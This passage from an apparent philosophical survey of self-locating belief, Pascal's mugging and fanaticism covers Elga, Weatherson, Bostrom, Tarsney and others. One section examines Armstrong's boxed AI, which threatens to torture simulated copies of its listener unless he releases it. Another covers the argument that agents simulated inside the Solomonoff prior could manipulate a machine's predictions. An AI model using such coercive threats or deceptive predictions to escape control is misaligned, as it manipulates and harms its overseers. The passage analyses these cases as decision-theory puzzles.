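Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind don't give him a good reason to think he is the original, because Dup has the same memories. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, when he will have forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he can't infer which time it is, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

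That supports some doubt, but not an even split. For the exact figure, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Al wakes with four possibilities to consider, and Elga makes three claims about his credences:

- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, since the coin has no effect on the duplication.
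- It should also be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

"Tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al" by the second claim, and "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and Al" by the third. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, at 45% each, and the two heads possibilities are at 5% each. Al should be 50% confident that he is Al, which is the sum of 45% for "tails and Al" and 5% for "heads and Al".

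To defend the third claim, Elga changes the case so that Al wakes if the coin lands heads and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, while the other man stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knew beforehand that someone would wake in this state however the coin landed, so Elga holds that he has learned nothing about the coin and should remain 10% confident that it landed heads.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this step is circular. Suppose Al's memories had left him 80% confident that he was Al. "Heads and Al" would then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and "tails and duplicate" a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Learning that one of these was true would raise his credence in heads to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. It would stay at 10% only if he had already divided his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate, which is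 what Elga set out to prove. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, likens the argument to a mistake about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the contestant sees no reason to switch, even though switching would double her chance of winning because the host's choice of door was informative.

Elga can reply that memories shared by both men give Al no reason to start at 80%. That is a plausible defence of the even split, but it appeals directly to the symmetry between the two men and no longer uses the coin.

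### Weatherson's objections

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) accepts the symmetry but denies that it justifies a precise probability. He distinguishes risk, where you have good reason to assign a particular probability, as with a fair roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where you don't. He argues that not knowing who you are is uncertainty, and that treating it as risk turns ignorance into a precise guide to action. Al can treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same imprecise credence, such as the range from 0.2 to 0.8.

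With one duplicate and the values used above, refusing has an expected loss of between 12 and 48 across that range, and surrendering has an expected loss of between 20 and 80. Neither act is better throughout the range, so Dr. Evil may now refuse. Adding duplicates does not necessarily force him to surrender, because the range can stay wide however many there are. Defenders of Elga will find this hard to accept when there are a million duplicates and one original.

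Weatherson also explains how a coin with a known chance could become uncertain when Al wakes. Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, the claims "the die landed on 2" and "horse 2 won" must be both true or both false, so her uncertainty about the race makes the die roll uncertain too. In the same way, the man who wakes in the coma case learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson says that having no reason to move his credence in either direction does not give the man a reason to keep it where it was.

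His other main objection concerns infinity. If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbers them, she must give each number the same credence of being hers. If that credence were positive, the total would exceed 1, so it must be zero. But then the total is also zero, although she is certain to have some number. This violates countable additivity, a standard rule of probability.

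Even a finite number of duplicates can cause trouble. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him on a six. On any other result, he will release Odysseus for now, make two duplicates of him as he was on entering the room, and tell them both the same story. He will then roll again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two duplicates of each, and so on. Odysseus reasons that his chance of torture is 1/6, the chance of a six. But if the process ends after one round, Dr. Evil tortures one man out of one; after two rounds, two out of three; after three, four out of seven. Under Indifference, his chance of torture is therefore above a half however many rounds there are. The two answers conflict even though the chance that the rolls never end is zero.

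Weatherson does not think these cases conclusively refute indifference, because its defenders can reject countable additivity, as Bruno de Finetti did for independent reasons. They would then have to give up the plausible inference that a claim has a probability above a half if its probability is above a half in every possible case.

He accepts that Elga can answer two further objections. The first is that, on some theories of evidence, Dr. Evil's evidence includes whatever he knows about his surroundings, so it differs from Dup's and might show him who he is. Elga can reject those theories. The second involves a thousand duplicates in a row of cells whose colours change so gradually that no one can tell neighbouring cells apart. Indifference between neighbours would then spread along the whole row, so a woman in a green cell would have to be as confident that she is in the red cell as that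 she is in the green one. Elga can reply that indifference applies only between positions that are indistinguishable from all the same positions, a condition neighbouring cells don't meet.

### An AI that claims to be simulating you

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong applied the idea to an AI confined to a box, where it can only compute and talk. Scott Alexander retells the puzzle in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). The AI threatens to torture a million conscious copies of its listener unless he lets it out. He replies that he does not care about copies. The AI says that it made them five minutes ago, that they are all hearing this message too, and asks how likely he is to be the real one.

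If the AI is telling the truth, indifference gives the listener a credence of 1,000,000/1,000,001 that he is a copy. But unlike Dr. Evil, he has no assurance that the message is true, and an AI that cannot copy anyone could print the same words. Suppose he allows for this and gives the claim a credence of one in a million. Elga's principle does not cover the next step, because it divides credence only among positions within one possible world, and the AI is honest in some worlds and lying in others.

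The listener could keep his credence in the claim at one in a million and divide it among the people the claim describes. He would get an enormously different result if he instead weighted each possible world by the number of people in it who are in his state, on the grounds that an honest AI would have created many more people who could be having this experience.

| Copies claimed | Credence of being a copy, claim held at 1 in a million | Credence of being a copy, worlds weighted by people |
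|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a million | 999,999 in a million |

Philosophers disagree about these rules in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 if she holds the coin's probability fixed, and 1/3, the answer Elga favours, if she weights each outcome by its number of wakings.

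Under the first rule, a claim alone can't make the listener more confident that he is a copy than that the claim is true. He should refuse unless torture is about a million times worse for him than releasing the AI. Under the second rule, the AI can make him more confident that he is a copy by claiming to run more copies, much as Pascal's mugger raises his offer, unless the listener's credence in the claim falls at least as fast as the number grows. He has a physical reason to lower his credence here, because a computer in a box can run only a limited number of minds.

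The accuracy of the copies also matters. An AI that has seen only typed messages has little information for reconstructing its listener's mind. It might instead invent people with plausible memories, who would not know that their pasts were fictional. But Elga's principle does not cover invented people whose experiences differ from those of the man outside. The listener's worry that he is such a person, and that someone with other experiences is outside, is then an ordinary sceptical hypothesis, like being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. Elga thinks it reasonable to give such hypotheses very little credence.

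Even if the AI says only that it *will* make the copies, those who exist next week and remember hearing the threat still count, because indifference applies to different times as well as different people, as with O'Leary. But they count only if they will exist, and an AI that someone switches off today cannot run them next week.

Suppose the listener had decided before the conversation to switch off any AI that made such a threat. An AI that could copy him exactly could predict this and would have little to gain by threatening him, so the threat is evidence that the AI cannot copy him. If an AI that could copy him would threaten him one time in a thousand, and one that could not would do so one time in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1/100, and his credence that the AI can copy him drops from one in a million to about one in 100 million.

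This protection is incomplete. The AI might run copies of him to find out whether he would refuse, and those copies would hear the threat too. He could be one of them, although the AI gains nothing from torturing a copy once the test is over. The AI might also carry out threats regardless of what it predicts. The case for refusing as a general policy depends on more than how likely he thinks these possibilities are.

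### The simulation argument

A target may suspect that she is simulated even if nobody claims that she is. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors; almost none of those that gain this ability run many such simulations; or we are almost certainly living in one.

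The arithmetic resembles Elga's. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand goes on to run a million simulated histories, each with as many people as a real one. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so about 99.9% of all people (1,000/1,001) are simulated. Bostrom needs a broader principle of indifference than Elga does, because these people's experiences resemble ours only in kind. He suggests dividing our credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, rather than concluding that we are simulated.

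Someone who accepts this has a credence of about a third that an agent with complete power over her exists. That greatly raises the probability of "the agent exists" in the table of four conditions, and it makes "it can identify you" easy to meet. But we can't infer from the argument what the simulators want. They might be historians who never interfere, or they might reward what a particular threat would punish. Without a reason to think they punish refusal rather than compliance, the difference between p_r and p_c stays at zero even if we are certainly simulated.

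A simulator also has trouble influencing a real person on a distant, unsimulated Earth. If it tells its copy of that person what it wants, the copy's experiences no longer match those of the original, who has received no message. If it stays silent, neither of them knows what to do. This problem doesn't arise in the cases of Dr. Evil and the boxed AI, because the threatener can address the original directly. A distant simulator has to rely on the original and the copy both inferring the same demand.

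In his essay, published half in jest on April Fools' Day, Alexander adds an assumption about the simulators' values that determines what they would demand. He supposes that superintelligences in different universes merge their values and end up caring about everyone. The merged superintelligence might then simulate mortals at the moment of death and reward those who had been good. If the simulators had different values, they would demand something different.

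### Agents inside the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that simulators could also influence a machine that uses Solomonoff's prior. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It runs as follows:

1. The prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have considerable weight.
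2. Some of those universes contain intelligent agents, since simple rules can produce complicated results.
3. Agents who discover that their physics is simple can work out that their universe has weight in the prior. They can also work out which easily described part of it a short program would read as its output.
4. The agents simulate other universes, look for someone using the prior to make an important decision, and write the data that person has observed into that part of their world. Their program then predicts the data correctly and keeps its weight.
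5. When the decision arrives, they write whatever prediction will lead the user to act as they wish.

This could create a threat without anyone sending a message. A machine deciding whether to meet a demand would take p_r and p_c from its predictions, and agents who wanted it to comply could manipulate those predictions to make refusal look disastrous. The machine could not detect them beforehand by observation, because their program would make the same predictions as an unmanipulated one about everything up to the decision.

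The agents' influence would depend on whether their program is shorter than the best honest one. A program that is 10 bits shorter gets about 1,000 times the weight. Xu argues that the agents' universe could have a short description. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, might need only about 16 bytes, including a starting pattern and a way of reading the output. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. An honest program must also specify where in our universe the data come from, which may take many bits.

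The agents can effectively shorten their program by being selective. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, those using a version of the prior that favours the agents, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on these would multiply the agents' weight by a billion to a trillion, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. These figures are guesses, and nobody has calculated the lengths of the two programs being compared.

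One objection is that a program that outputs accurate predictions and then deceptive ones must be longer than one whose predictions stay accurate. Xu answers that the program specifies only a universe, and the agents who evolve there choose to deceive, so the program needs no instruction to deceive. A second objection is that the agents would appear too late to control a simple output, such as a cell read from the universe's first moment. But the accurate program also has to start reading at a particular time, and a short program can specify a very large number, and so a very late time.

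Simulating other universes would also take vast computing power, which the agents might prefer to use for something else. Xu replies that the amount needed is largely fixed and that they could spread it over many universes. *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument* (2024), by a writer known as nostalgebraist, raises a related doubt. Using the prior exactly means running every program, including the agents' own universe, so its user must have far more computing power than they do. The argument works only if the agents can still understand that user well enough to control the result. A commenter answered that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency.

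Agents with opposite aims might cancel each other out, as the gods in the many-gods objection were supposed to. Xu thinks exact cancellation is unlikely, both because the exponential penalty for length could let one simple universe outweigh all the others and because agents with different values would care about different decisions. Even 100 equally weighted universes could take turns, each interfering with a probability of 1%. This is a reply to the claim that the agents' influence must be zero, but it doesn't establish the direction of that influence.

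In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on AIXI, says he now takes the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's rule does not assume that a computer inside the universe is running it, and he thinks outside agents might be able to exploit this mistake, though he still has many reservations. A commenter points out that the argument may not apply to the approximations that real machines would have to use. For instance, a penalty for running time would reduce the weight of programs that simulate whole universes, but it has the problem with astronomy described earlier.

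David Matolcsi claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that a more general argument can replace the one based on the Solomonoff prior. If he is right, changing a machine's prior would not be enough to protect it. A machine that had never used the Solomonoff prior could still come to suspect that it was in a simulation, and would then have to guess what the simulators wanted.

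## Decision rules for tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Suppose a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill N people if you refuse. After weighing the evidence, you estimate that refusing raises the probability of those deaths by 10⁻¹⁴. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) cites GiveWell's estimate that its most cost-effective programme saves a life for about $3,500. At that rate, five dollars could save 1/700 of a life. Anyone who maximises the expected number of lives saved should pay the stranger once N passes about 140 billion, because 140 billion × 10⁻¹⁴ is roughly 1/700.

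A stranger who threatens to harm N people can always make N large enough that the expected harm of refusing him exceeds that of complying, unless your credence in the threat falls as fast as N grows. If it doesn't, you can refuse him only by changing your decision rule.

### Fifty thousand trades

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2021) show that every rule for handling tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has at least one of three unattractive features. They argue from a sequence of trades, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates with a story. You have one year to live. The devil offers you ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. Once you accept, he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², then a thousand with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies your possible lifespan by ten and your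 chance of getting it by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you almost certainly die at once. If you had stopped after ten trades, you would have had a better than 0.99 chance of living ten billion years.

Under a *reckless* theory, the whole sequence of trades is an improvement. Under a *timid* theory, you may stop at some point, which means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under a *non-transitive* theory, every single trade is an improvement, but the last position is not better than the first. The first two faults are familiar from ordinary life. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis compares timidity to letting yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and recklessness to borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark for the deposit on a party to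 celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery.

The sequence works for threats if we replace happy years with days of agony. You would rather have one day of agony for certain than a 0.999 chance of ten days, and you would rather have that than a 0.998 chance of a hundred. After 50,000 comparisons, you reach a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ days. If "better than" is transitive, you should accept a certain day of agony to escape that risk, which is what a mugger wants you to conclude. To avoid this conclusion without giving up transitivity, you have to say at some step that ten times as many days of agony is no worse if the probability is 0.1% lower.

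Tarsney finds that the formal arguments about fanaticism, the more common name for recklessness, apply to losses in the same way as to gains. But a person can accept fanaticism about losses and reject it about gains. If you think the value of happiness levels off at an upper limit but the badness of suffering has no limit, you will turn down the happy days that Bostrom's mugger promises and still pay Yudkowsky's stranger. Limiting the value of gains alone therefore doesn't protect you against threats. Tarsney expects many people to find fanaticism about harms easier to accept than fanaticism about gains. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, likewise thinks it less controversial that each extra life of suffering is as bad as the last than that each extra happy life is as good as the last.

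### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept the reckless conclusion. He defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any modest gain and any probability above zero, there is a finite gain so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest gain for certain. Applied to threats, fanaticism implies that you should accept any given loss to avoid any given chance of a harm, if the harm is large enough.

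His main example is a choice between two charities. One would use $2,000 to prevent a death from malaria. The other would research computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future and might run infinitely many happy minds. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the malaria charity would save a billion people.

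Wilkinson concedes that this verdict is counterintuitive but distrusts the intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett accepts that first impressions of small probabilities are unreliable but finds that his opposition to fanaticism grows on reflection. He points out that, with modest further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good that is certain, and so should devote her life to pursuing such chances.

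Wilkinson also objects to stopping partway through a sequence of trades. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, 9,999,999 trades lead from a small certain gain to a 0.00001% chance of an enormous one. Anyone who rejects the final gamble but accepts transitivity must reject at least one tiny reduction in probability, however large the gain offered in return.

Another argument for fanaticism starts from the interests of individuals. Imagine a million groups of 100 people. Under plan A, a lottery picks one group and everybody in it dies. Under plan B, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 100 million people die, and otherwise nobody does. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying under either plan. If the plans are equally bad for every individual, they seem equally bad overall. You would presumably sacrifice one life to stop plan A, which is certain to kill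 100 people, so you should also sacrifice one life to stop plan B. With more groups, the argument covers any probability, however small.

Tarsney, who develops a formal version of this argument, rejects its main premise. In his counterexample, humanity must flee a black hole and can build only one of two spacecraft. One works only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the other works only if we are alone. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the choice does not change anyone's own chance of survival. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second craft, because some civilisation will then probably survive in either case. The example gives a good reason to care about how risks are correlated, but it does not clearly help the target of a threat. She may fear plan B more than plan A because only plan B could kill everybody, and then she will give in more readily.

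### Ancient Egypt and the mugger

Derek Parfit objected to a theory because it made whether we should have children depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson raises an updated version of this Egyptology objection against those who reject fanaticism. The table adapts an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value* to a threat. It includes deaths in an ancient disaster. You cannot affect these deaths, and you do not know how many there were.

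| Probability | 24% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if you pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths if you refuse | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths in Egypt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total if you pay** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total if you refuse** | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Leaving Egypt aside, you are choosing between one certain death and a 24% chance of five, and cautious and daring people could reasonably disagree about which to choose. Once you count Egypt, however, paying gives a better distribution of total deaths. Whichever you choose, each total from 1 to 5 has a probability of at least 19%. The remaining 5% falls on a total of 1 if you pay and a total of 5 if you refuse. So for any number of deaths, paying gives you at least as good a chance of keeping the total at or below that number, and for some numbers a better one. This means that paying *stochastically dominates*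 refusing, and few decision theorists would defend choosing a dominated act.

So paying is better once you count the Egyptians. If their fate is irrelevant, paying must also be better when you leave them out. With more columns, the construction covers any chance p of losing n + 1 lives, however small, as long as p × (n + 1) is greater than 1. Expected value favors paying under the same condition. Someone who still refuses to pay must either choose a dominated act or accept that the Egyptians' fate is relevant to the decision.

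She might say that uncertainty about the past matters but known facts about it do not. Wilkinson directs his Indology objection at this reply. In the example, she would pay before learning the Egyptian death toll, even though she could predict that she would refuse after learning it, whatever the number was.

These arguments can lead to a contradiction when gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose game A creates 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of tosses a dime takes to land heads. Game B has the same probabilities but creates one life fewer in each case, so A dominates B. If distant events are irrelevant, playing A both here and on a remote planet should be better than playing B in both places. But a penny toss can decide which B game creates 1 life and which creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Together the B games then create 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives, as many as two A games that share the same dime.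 Dominance therefore makes the two pairs equally good, which contradicts the claim that the A pair is better.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Wilkinson's Indology argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas. Tarsney credits Russell with showing that premises like theirs are inconsistent in infinite cases. Defenders of fanaticism can restrict the premises to finite gambles, which is all their argument needs. Tarsney replies that the reasons for believing the premises apply equally well to infinite gambles, so the inconsistency there should weaken our confidence in the premises in all cases.

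### What fanatics must put up with

A hypothetical machine tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, then kills 2 people if that took one toss, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the expected total is infinite. A fanatic who counts lives would sacrifice a million people to stop the machine, although it has only about a 1-in-500,000 chance of killing that many. This is the 18th-century St. Petersburg game with deaths in place of winnings. Tarsney shows that any fanatic, even one who does not maximise expected value, must accept that some gambles are better or worse than every one of their possible outcomes.

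He then uses such gambles to build a sequence of choices that leaves the fanatic worse off. In the machine example, a second, identical machine makes its tosses and displays a number. You can cancel the first machine by accepting that many deaths plus one. You will always agree, because you prefer any finite number of deaths to the first machine. You have then swapped the first machine for an identical one that kills one more person. Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is to accept this result and deny that it shows irrationality, since perfect protection may be too much to ask when the possibilities are infinite. De Blanc's theorem suggests that an agent with unbounded utility and a complexity prior would face the infinite sums even if no one built a machine.

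Defenders of expected utility often say that it does best in the long run. That argument supports insuring a fleet of ships, but it is a poor reason to pay muggers. If you paid five dollars every day for 80 years, each time with a one-in-10¹⁴ chance that the threat was real, you would spend about $146,000 and have a chance of about 3 in 10 billion of ever having paid a genuine threatener. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) makes the same point with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a minute chance of paradise in return for 50 years of torture for everyone on Earth, and repeats the offer every 50 years. Pascal accepts each time because of the expected value. Refusing every time is almost certain to turn out best, so the long-run argument supports refusing.

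### Planning for your own mistakes

Someone who maximises expected utility might hope to resist muggers by allowing for her errors in judging tiny probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) examines this hope in a dialogue that continues Bostrom's story. Pascal has just given a mugger his wallet, which he valued at one happy day. His friend Arnauld warns him about a gang that asks people for their credence, p, that a mugger will deliver, and then promises a large enough reward to win them over. Suppose the next mugger promises 1.5/p happy days, so the offer looks 50% better than keeping the wallet.

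In Russell's simplest model, half the muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the credence a mugger deserves averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. By Pascal's present lights, this offer is worth about 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse.
- If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. This offer is worth more than 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept.

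Pascal therefore plans to turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. He objects that if he knew his guesses were worthless, he would ignore them and use the average. Arnauld agrees, but replies that real people have some ability to judge honesty and may still give their judgments the wrong weight.

Arnauld also gives a reason to expect overestimates. If you are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, your estimates will be too high on average. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle figure. You should correct for that bias, and the correction may justify refusing a mugger who makes a modest offer. But the correction is always finite, so he can overcome it by raising the offer. The same arithmetic applies if he threatens days of agony instead of promising happy ones.

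### Putting a limit on utility

The orthodox way to avoid fanaticism is to maximise expected utility with a utility function that has upper and lower limits. For example, the badness of N deaths could be N/(N + 1 billion), which approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it.

| Deaths | Badness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 million | 0.000999 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.999001 |
| 3^^^^3 | just under 1 |

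Losing five dollars, or 1/700 of a life, has a badness of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². If your credence in the threat is 10⁻¹⁴, its expected badness is below 10⁻¹⁴ whatever number the stranger names, so you refuse. But if your credence were 10⁻¹¹ and he named a large enough number, you would pay. Lowering the limit on badness far enough would make you refuse in that case too, while raising it would make you pay at lower credences. Kosonen notes that her story about Satan works even if utility is limited, provided the limits are very distant.

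The drawback of this protection is near-indifference to further harm once the harm is already great. In the table, going from a trillion deaths to 3^^^^3 is less bad than going from none to a million. The rule also leads to desperate gambles. Under it, someone facing a trillion certain deaths should prefer a 99.9% chance of 3^^^^3 deaths and a 0.1% chance of none, because the gamble's expected badness is below 0.999.

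Past deaths cause a further problem. If the total includes the roughly 100 billion people who have already died, one more death counts about 10,000 times less than in the table. The importance of saving somebody then depends on how many ancient Egyptians there were. Barrett gives a more extreme example with happy lives. You are almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that it contains only you. One act would add 10⁶⁰ lives in the large world, and the other would add a single life in the small one. If the value of 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the upper limit, you should choose to add the single life. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical, since it means preferring a tiny chance of a tiny gain to a near-certainty of an enormous one.

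One reply is that the limit applies to your attitude to risk, so each death is as bad as the last but affects your decisions less. This answers the charge of callousness but leaves the choices unchanged. Kosonen shows that bounded theories combined with a morality that adds up people's welfare can also recommend gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

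Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended the idea. If your threshold is one in a million, you treat a credence of 10⁻¹⁴ as zero, so the stranger's threat doesn't affect your decision, however much harm he threatens.

The results of a rule that ignores improbable outcomes depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose an enemy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching you and has promised to choose one of 10,000 tortures at random. Each torture has a probability of one in ten million, so the rule would ignore all of them. You could group them together as "torture", but then you need a principle for grouping. Without one, a threatener could decide whether you take his threat seriously by describing it in more or less detail.

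*Tail discounting* avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring both ends. With a threshold of one in a million, you ignore the worst outcomes up to that total probability, and do the same for the best. The 10,000 tortures still count because their combined probability exceeds the threshold.

But tail discounting fails when the threatened harm might happen anyway. Suppose the stranger threatens to wipe out humanity, which you already think has a 1% chance of happening from other causes. Ignoring the worst one-in-a-million tail of outcomes leaves nearly all of that 1% in place, so the extra 10⁻¹⁴ counts in full. If humanity's future would otherwise contain 10 billion lives a century for a billion years, or 10¹⁷ lives in all, the threat puts 1,000 expected lives at stake and you should pay. Barrett and Tarsney both stress this weakness, and Tarsney adds that most real decisions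 about catastrophe slightly change a risk that is already substantial.

Barrett is most attracted to a version that discounts tiny probabilities of *making a difference*. You compare each act with what would have happened otherwise, and ignore a large difference if it is improbable enough. You can then refuse the stranger whatever the existing risk of extinction. However, people who follow this rule can do badly as a group. If each of a billion people could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion for five dollars, and all of them used a threshold of one in a million, they would all keep their money and together pass up a reduction of ten percentage points. The underlying objection in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) is that we should care about how things turn out, not about how much of it was our doing.

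The same paper proves that ignoring all small shifts in probability leads to serious trouble. Suppose a wheel has a million equal sectors, each marked with two million years. Somebody will spin it once, and humanity will suffer for the number of years it lands on. Before the spin, a stranger offers to take one year off every sector if he can add a million years to sector 1. You accept, because the trade takes a year off whatever the wheel lands on and you ignore the one-in-a-million risk of the extra million. He then makes the same offer for sector 2, and so on around the wheel. After a million trades, every sector has lost a million years and gained a million, so you are back where you started, even though you preferred each arrangement to the one before it. If he charged you a cent per trade, you have also lost $10,000.

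Tarsney's proof assumes only that there is always a worse outcome, that you prefer a better certain outcome to a worse one, and that your preferences are not circular. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel had already posed a related dilemma for people who ignore small probabilities. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, and nobody should ignore all of them, so these people need a way to decide which outcomes count. Cibinel argues that any such method leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences. Tarsney grants that the circles can be very long, which makes people with such preferences hard to exploit in practice, but he still considers the circularity a serious problem.

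Kosonen studies a different way to exploit discounters, which she considers a difficult challenge. Suppose you hold free insurance against a catastrophe that can happen only if a particular danger arises. The danger has a one in 1,000 chance of arising, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one in 100,000 chance of following. The overall risk is one in 100 million, which is below your threshold of one in a million, so you pay a cent to swap the insurance for a promise of $50 if the danger arises. If it does, the risk rises above your threshold, and you hand over the $50 to get the insurance back. Either way, you end up with the protection you started with and one cent less.

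Foresight would stop you from making that exchange, but it can also lose you money. Suppose you are promised $50 and know that you would later trade it for insurance. You now think that trade would be a mistake, so you pay a cent to have the offer withdrawn, although you could have kept the cent and declined the offer. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid this, including making a plan and sticking to it. That would work here, but you would have to follow the plan even after the danger became too probable for you to ignore.

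Barrett does not think the problems with discounting tiny probabilities should drive anyone to fanaticism, because fanatics face nearly identical ones. The coin-tossing machine gives this some support, since it can be used to exploit a fanatic, whereas someone who discounts the tails can treat the machine's toll as finite. But the two cases are not quite equal, because exploiting a fanatic this way takes a gamble with infinitely many outcomes, while exploiting a discounter takes only finitely many.

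### Dominance and uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a much less demanding rule, which forbids an act only if another act stochastically dominates it. If you consider only the mugger's threat, neither paying nor refusing dominates. Refusing gives you a better chance of losing nothing, and paying gives you a better chance of avoiding the deaths, so the rule permits either. It looks too weak to be useful, because it also seems to permit every kind of caution or risk-taking in ordinary life.

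Uncertainty about things you cannot affect makes the dominance rule stricter. In the Egyptian table, paying became dominant only when we included deaths unrelated to the choice. Wilkinson uses this effect to argue for fanaticism. Tarsney instead accepts that background uncertainty matters and asks how much of it dominance requires. He proves that the act with the higher expected value always becomes dominant if the background is uncertain enough. For any fixed amount of background uncertainty, however, that act does not become dominant if its advantage depends on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme outcome.

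Tarsney gives an approximate threshold in his later work. Let W be the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of your estimates of the value in the rest of the world. Let s be the value you give up for safety, in the same units. If the harm is enormous and the background distribution has heavy tails, the safer option dominates when it reduces the probability of harm by more than about s/W.

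If W is a billion lives and the price is equivalent to 1/700 of a life, the threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Your credence of 10⁻¹⁴ is over a hundred times smaller, so you may refuse even if the stranger threatens 3^^^^3 people. With a credence of 10⁻¹¹, you would have to pay if he named a large enough number.

Tarsney regards uncertainty of billions of lives as a low estimate, because we know little about how many animals have lived or whether their lives were good. If W were a trillion, the threshold would drop to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and you would have to pay the stranger at a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ after all. It is odd that uncertainty about prehistoric animals should decide whether you give in to a threat. Tarsney defends the dependence on background uncertainty, but the Egyptology objection is that this kind of dependence is absurd.

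The rule is more lenient when the target fears only for herself, as in Roko's basilisk. The background uncertainty is then about how the rest of her own life will go. If its width is equivalent to 20 good years, or about 7,300 days, and complying would be as bad for her as losing one day, the threshold is roughly 1 in 7,300. She may refuse at any lower probability, including the middle estimate of 3 in a million from the earlier table of six conditions. She may be free to refuse even above the threshold, because one person's lifetime may lack the heavy tails that the result requires.

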